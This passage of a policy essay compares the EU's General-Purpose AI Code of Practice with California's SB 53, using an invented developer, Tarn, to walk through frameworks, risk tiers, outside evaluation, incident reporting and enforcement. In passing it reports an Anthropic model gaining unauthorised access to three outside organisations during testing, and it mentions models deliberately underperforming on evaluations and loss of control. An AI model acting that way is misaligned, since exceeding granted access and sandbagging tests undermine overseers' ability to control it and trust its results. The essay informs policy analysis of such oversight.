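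If the companies meet that date, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires audits. But minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they must choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline does not break the law.

Congress could also override state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a provision in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state laws on AI risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). SB 53 took effect five weeks later, but it does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode it without passing a replacement, California's AI law would no longer require developers to follow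 their own frameworks.

A federal law that replaced state laws might be stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, published by Politico in October 2026, would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill would also have let the government block a model if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this power was too weak, but SB 53 gives California no power to block a model.

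## How far the European Union's code of practice makes them binding

The European Union, unlike California, can order a developer to withdraw an AI model. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers models in the EU. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which are at least as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore do harm on a large scale. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

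The Act leaves most of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security Chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for these developers.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and gets less paperwork and more legal certainty. A developer that does not sign has to show its compliance in some other way. The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not for breaking the code itself. But a signatory that ignored the code would lose its simplest way of showing that it had obeyed the Act.

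### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have all published their own frameworks. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It has made the same commitments on catastrophic risk as the other signatories. This was a large step for xAI, because its own framework did not promise to stop development.

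Meta refused to sign the code. Four other companies with published frameworks, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA, are not on the list of signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The Act still applies to any of them that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

Mistral signed the code but still had no published framework in July 2026. This is not necessarily a breach, because Mistral may have no model in the systemic-risk category. Even if it does, a signatory has to publish a summary of its framework only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

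### From framework to release

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has signed the code and is preparing a new model. It starts by writing a framework that sets out when it will test its models, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards each level of risk requires. These elements were already common in the companies' own frameworks, which Williams and Freund describe as a foundation for regulation in Europe and the United States. Tarn must also estimate when its models will reach a higher level of risk than any it has built so far. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and then has five business days to show the full text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

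Next, Tarn identifies the risks. It has to look for any that could be systemic, and it cannot leave out these four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The code goes further than some leading frameworks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework three months before the code appeared, and Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Both companies signed the code, so they have to assess these risks whatever their own policies cover.

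Tarn then tests the model. Its testers have to draw out dangerous abilities at least as well as the likely attackers could, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Companies had promised similar tests, but the code is more specific about their quality. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not let the model reason step by step. A signatory that ran evaluations this way now would probably fall short of the code's requirements.

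Tarn must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the new model is no riskier than one that has already passed or Tarn searched early and found nobody suitable. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This requirement goes clearly further than the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which the companies promise outside testing only when they see a need or a rule requires it. After release, Tarn must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its second Risk Report.

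The code also limits how far Tarn can narrow its security standard. Tarn chooses which attackers to defend against, but it must include insiders and criminal groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million. Samwald and colleagues count senior managers and researchers among the possible insiders. Two months before the code appeared, Anthropic had excluded employees with access to the model weights from the attackers its ASL-3 standard must defend against, so on this point the code requires more than Anthropic's policy did.

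If Tarn decides to release the model, it sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why Tarn considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. It also contains the results of every relevant test, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can form their own view. Tarn may redact only what national security law requires it to. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

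Developers already published much of this information in system cards, and Williams and Freund found Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what the code expects. But those documents contain only what each company chose to publish, while the AI Office also sees the unpublished parts.

### Incidents and updates

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Tarn has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period begins when Tarn learns that its model was involved.

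These rules cover more than SB 53, whose reporting threshold the Hugging Face break-in did not meet. Under the code, a serious breach must be reported even if it injures nobody, and Samwald and colleagues apply this duty to a model's whole life, including its development. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. His complaint does not prove that OpenAI missed the five-day deadline, since the blog post may have appeared before the deadline passed.

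At least once a year, Tarn has to check whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. If it finds breaches that could recur, it must plan how to prevent them. When it changes the framework, it has to record how and why in a changelog. The AI Office also receives the complete new text, so it can spot changes that the changelog omits, as Anthropic's changelog did in 2024.

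### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The code's most demanding commitment is that a signatory will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the signatory must first make them acceptable. That may mean adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assessing the risk again. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had promised much the same, but no regulator could act if they broke those commitments.

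Tarn still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the four named risks, it has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached. It must explain how these tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail. The margin is similar to the one in Anthropic's first policy, but the code doesn't set a number for it.

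xAI's numerical limits from 2025 could not serve as tiers, because they measure a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. But the code does not answer Simeon Campos's complaint in 2023 that developers never said how likely a catastrophe they would accept. Tarn may estimate a risk as "moderate" without giving a probability.

A company could therefore try to set lax criteria, and the main obstacle is that the AI Office can question its reasons. Samwald and colleagues say that every commitment should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and they define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for that aim. Vague wording thus helps a developer less than it helped OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company interpreted its own clause. Even so, the AI Office has no official limit to compare a company's limit with, so it would have to show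 in each case that the company's was too high.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

The code contains no competitor clause, so a rival's careless release does not entitle Tarn to lower its safeguards. Tarn has to judge the risks from its own model.

Tarn can skip outside evaluation and some reporting for a new model that poses no more risk than an older one that has passed the full assessment. A model released before the code appeared can also serve as the comparison, unless there is reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Tarn must know the older model in detail, including its design and safeguards, which in practice rules out most of its rivals' closed models. Tarn is also exempt from the security commitment for any model less capable than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

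One remaining gap is that the code does not expressly forbid a company to treat a risk as acceptable because rivals' models already pose it. Meta's framework in effect treats risks this way. A signatory that tried this would have to explain how it kept the overall risk acceptable, which would be hard if the rival's model was itself dangerous.

In other respects, competition can only make the code stricter. A signatory's framework and tests must be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond what developers already accept as best practice. If a rival invents a better test for biological weapons knowledge, Tarn may have to adopt it or find something as good.

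### Could a signatory drop its pause commitment?

Anthropic had already signed the code when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. That commitment was in its voluntary policy, so dropping it did not change what the company had promised under the code.

Suppose instead that the promise had been in the framework Anthropic gave to the AI Office. Anthropic could have deleted it, as long as it explained the change and sent the Office the new text within five business days. But Anthropic would still have been committed not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, because every signatory of the code promises this. To escape that commitment, it would have had to leave the code and show in another way that it was meeting its duties under the Act.

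A company that wants to avoid stopping would do better to change its criteria. Suppose Tarn again raises its hacking threshold from 60 to 80 percent because a new model has scored 64. Under the code, as under SB 53, Tarn would not need permission, but it would have to show that the new limit still left a safety margin, and the AI Office could ask to test the model. Raising the threshold would be riskier and more expensive than in California, though still possible.

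The code forbids Anthropic to go ahead with a model whose risk is too high, which the company's own policy does not. This brings back the temptation to play down the risk, which Anthropic gave as a reason for rewriting its policy. The code reduces the problem because officials who do not share that interest see the evidence, but there must be enough of them, with enough skill, to notice when a company has reached a convenient conclusion.

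### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on developers until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. For models released before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission can now demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR. It can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU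 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers and had found the Office very cooperative before its new powers began.

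The most serious requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and another test, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

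On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced a fine or a finding against any developer.

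The Act exempts research, so an investigation would have to settle whether that exemption covers internal testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers the summer's two incidents, since they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. Signatories have promised to control risks throughout development, but if the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission may be unable to punish them for failing to control risks at that stage. The most dangerous moments of 2026 came before release, so the code could be weakest during the period when developers most need supervision.

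The AI Office is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has gained a lead scientific adviser and can call on a panel of independent experts, which held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That may help it more than extra staff would, because employees are often the only people who know that a company has ignored its own tests.

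Enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models began on schedule, although the EU has delayed other parts of the AI Act. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

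### The code and SB 53 compared

| Subject | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The developer sets measurable tiers for four named risks and justifies them to the AI Office | The developer describes the thresholds it has chosen |
| Duty to stop | A signatory may not develop, release or use a model while it considers the risk unacceptable | None, unless the developer's own framework contains one |
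| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions, and the AI Office can test it too | The developer describes how it uses third parties, and may not have to use any |
| Penalties | For breaking the Act, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own framework |
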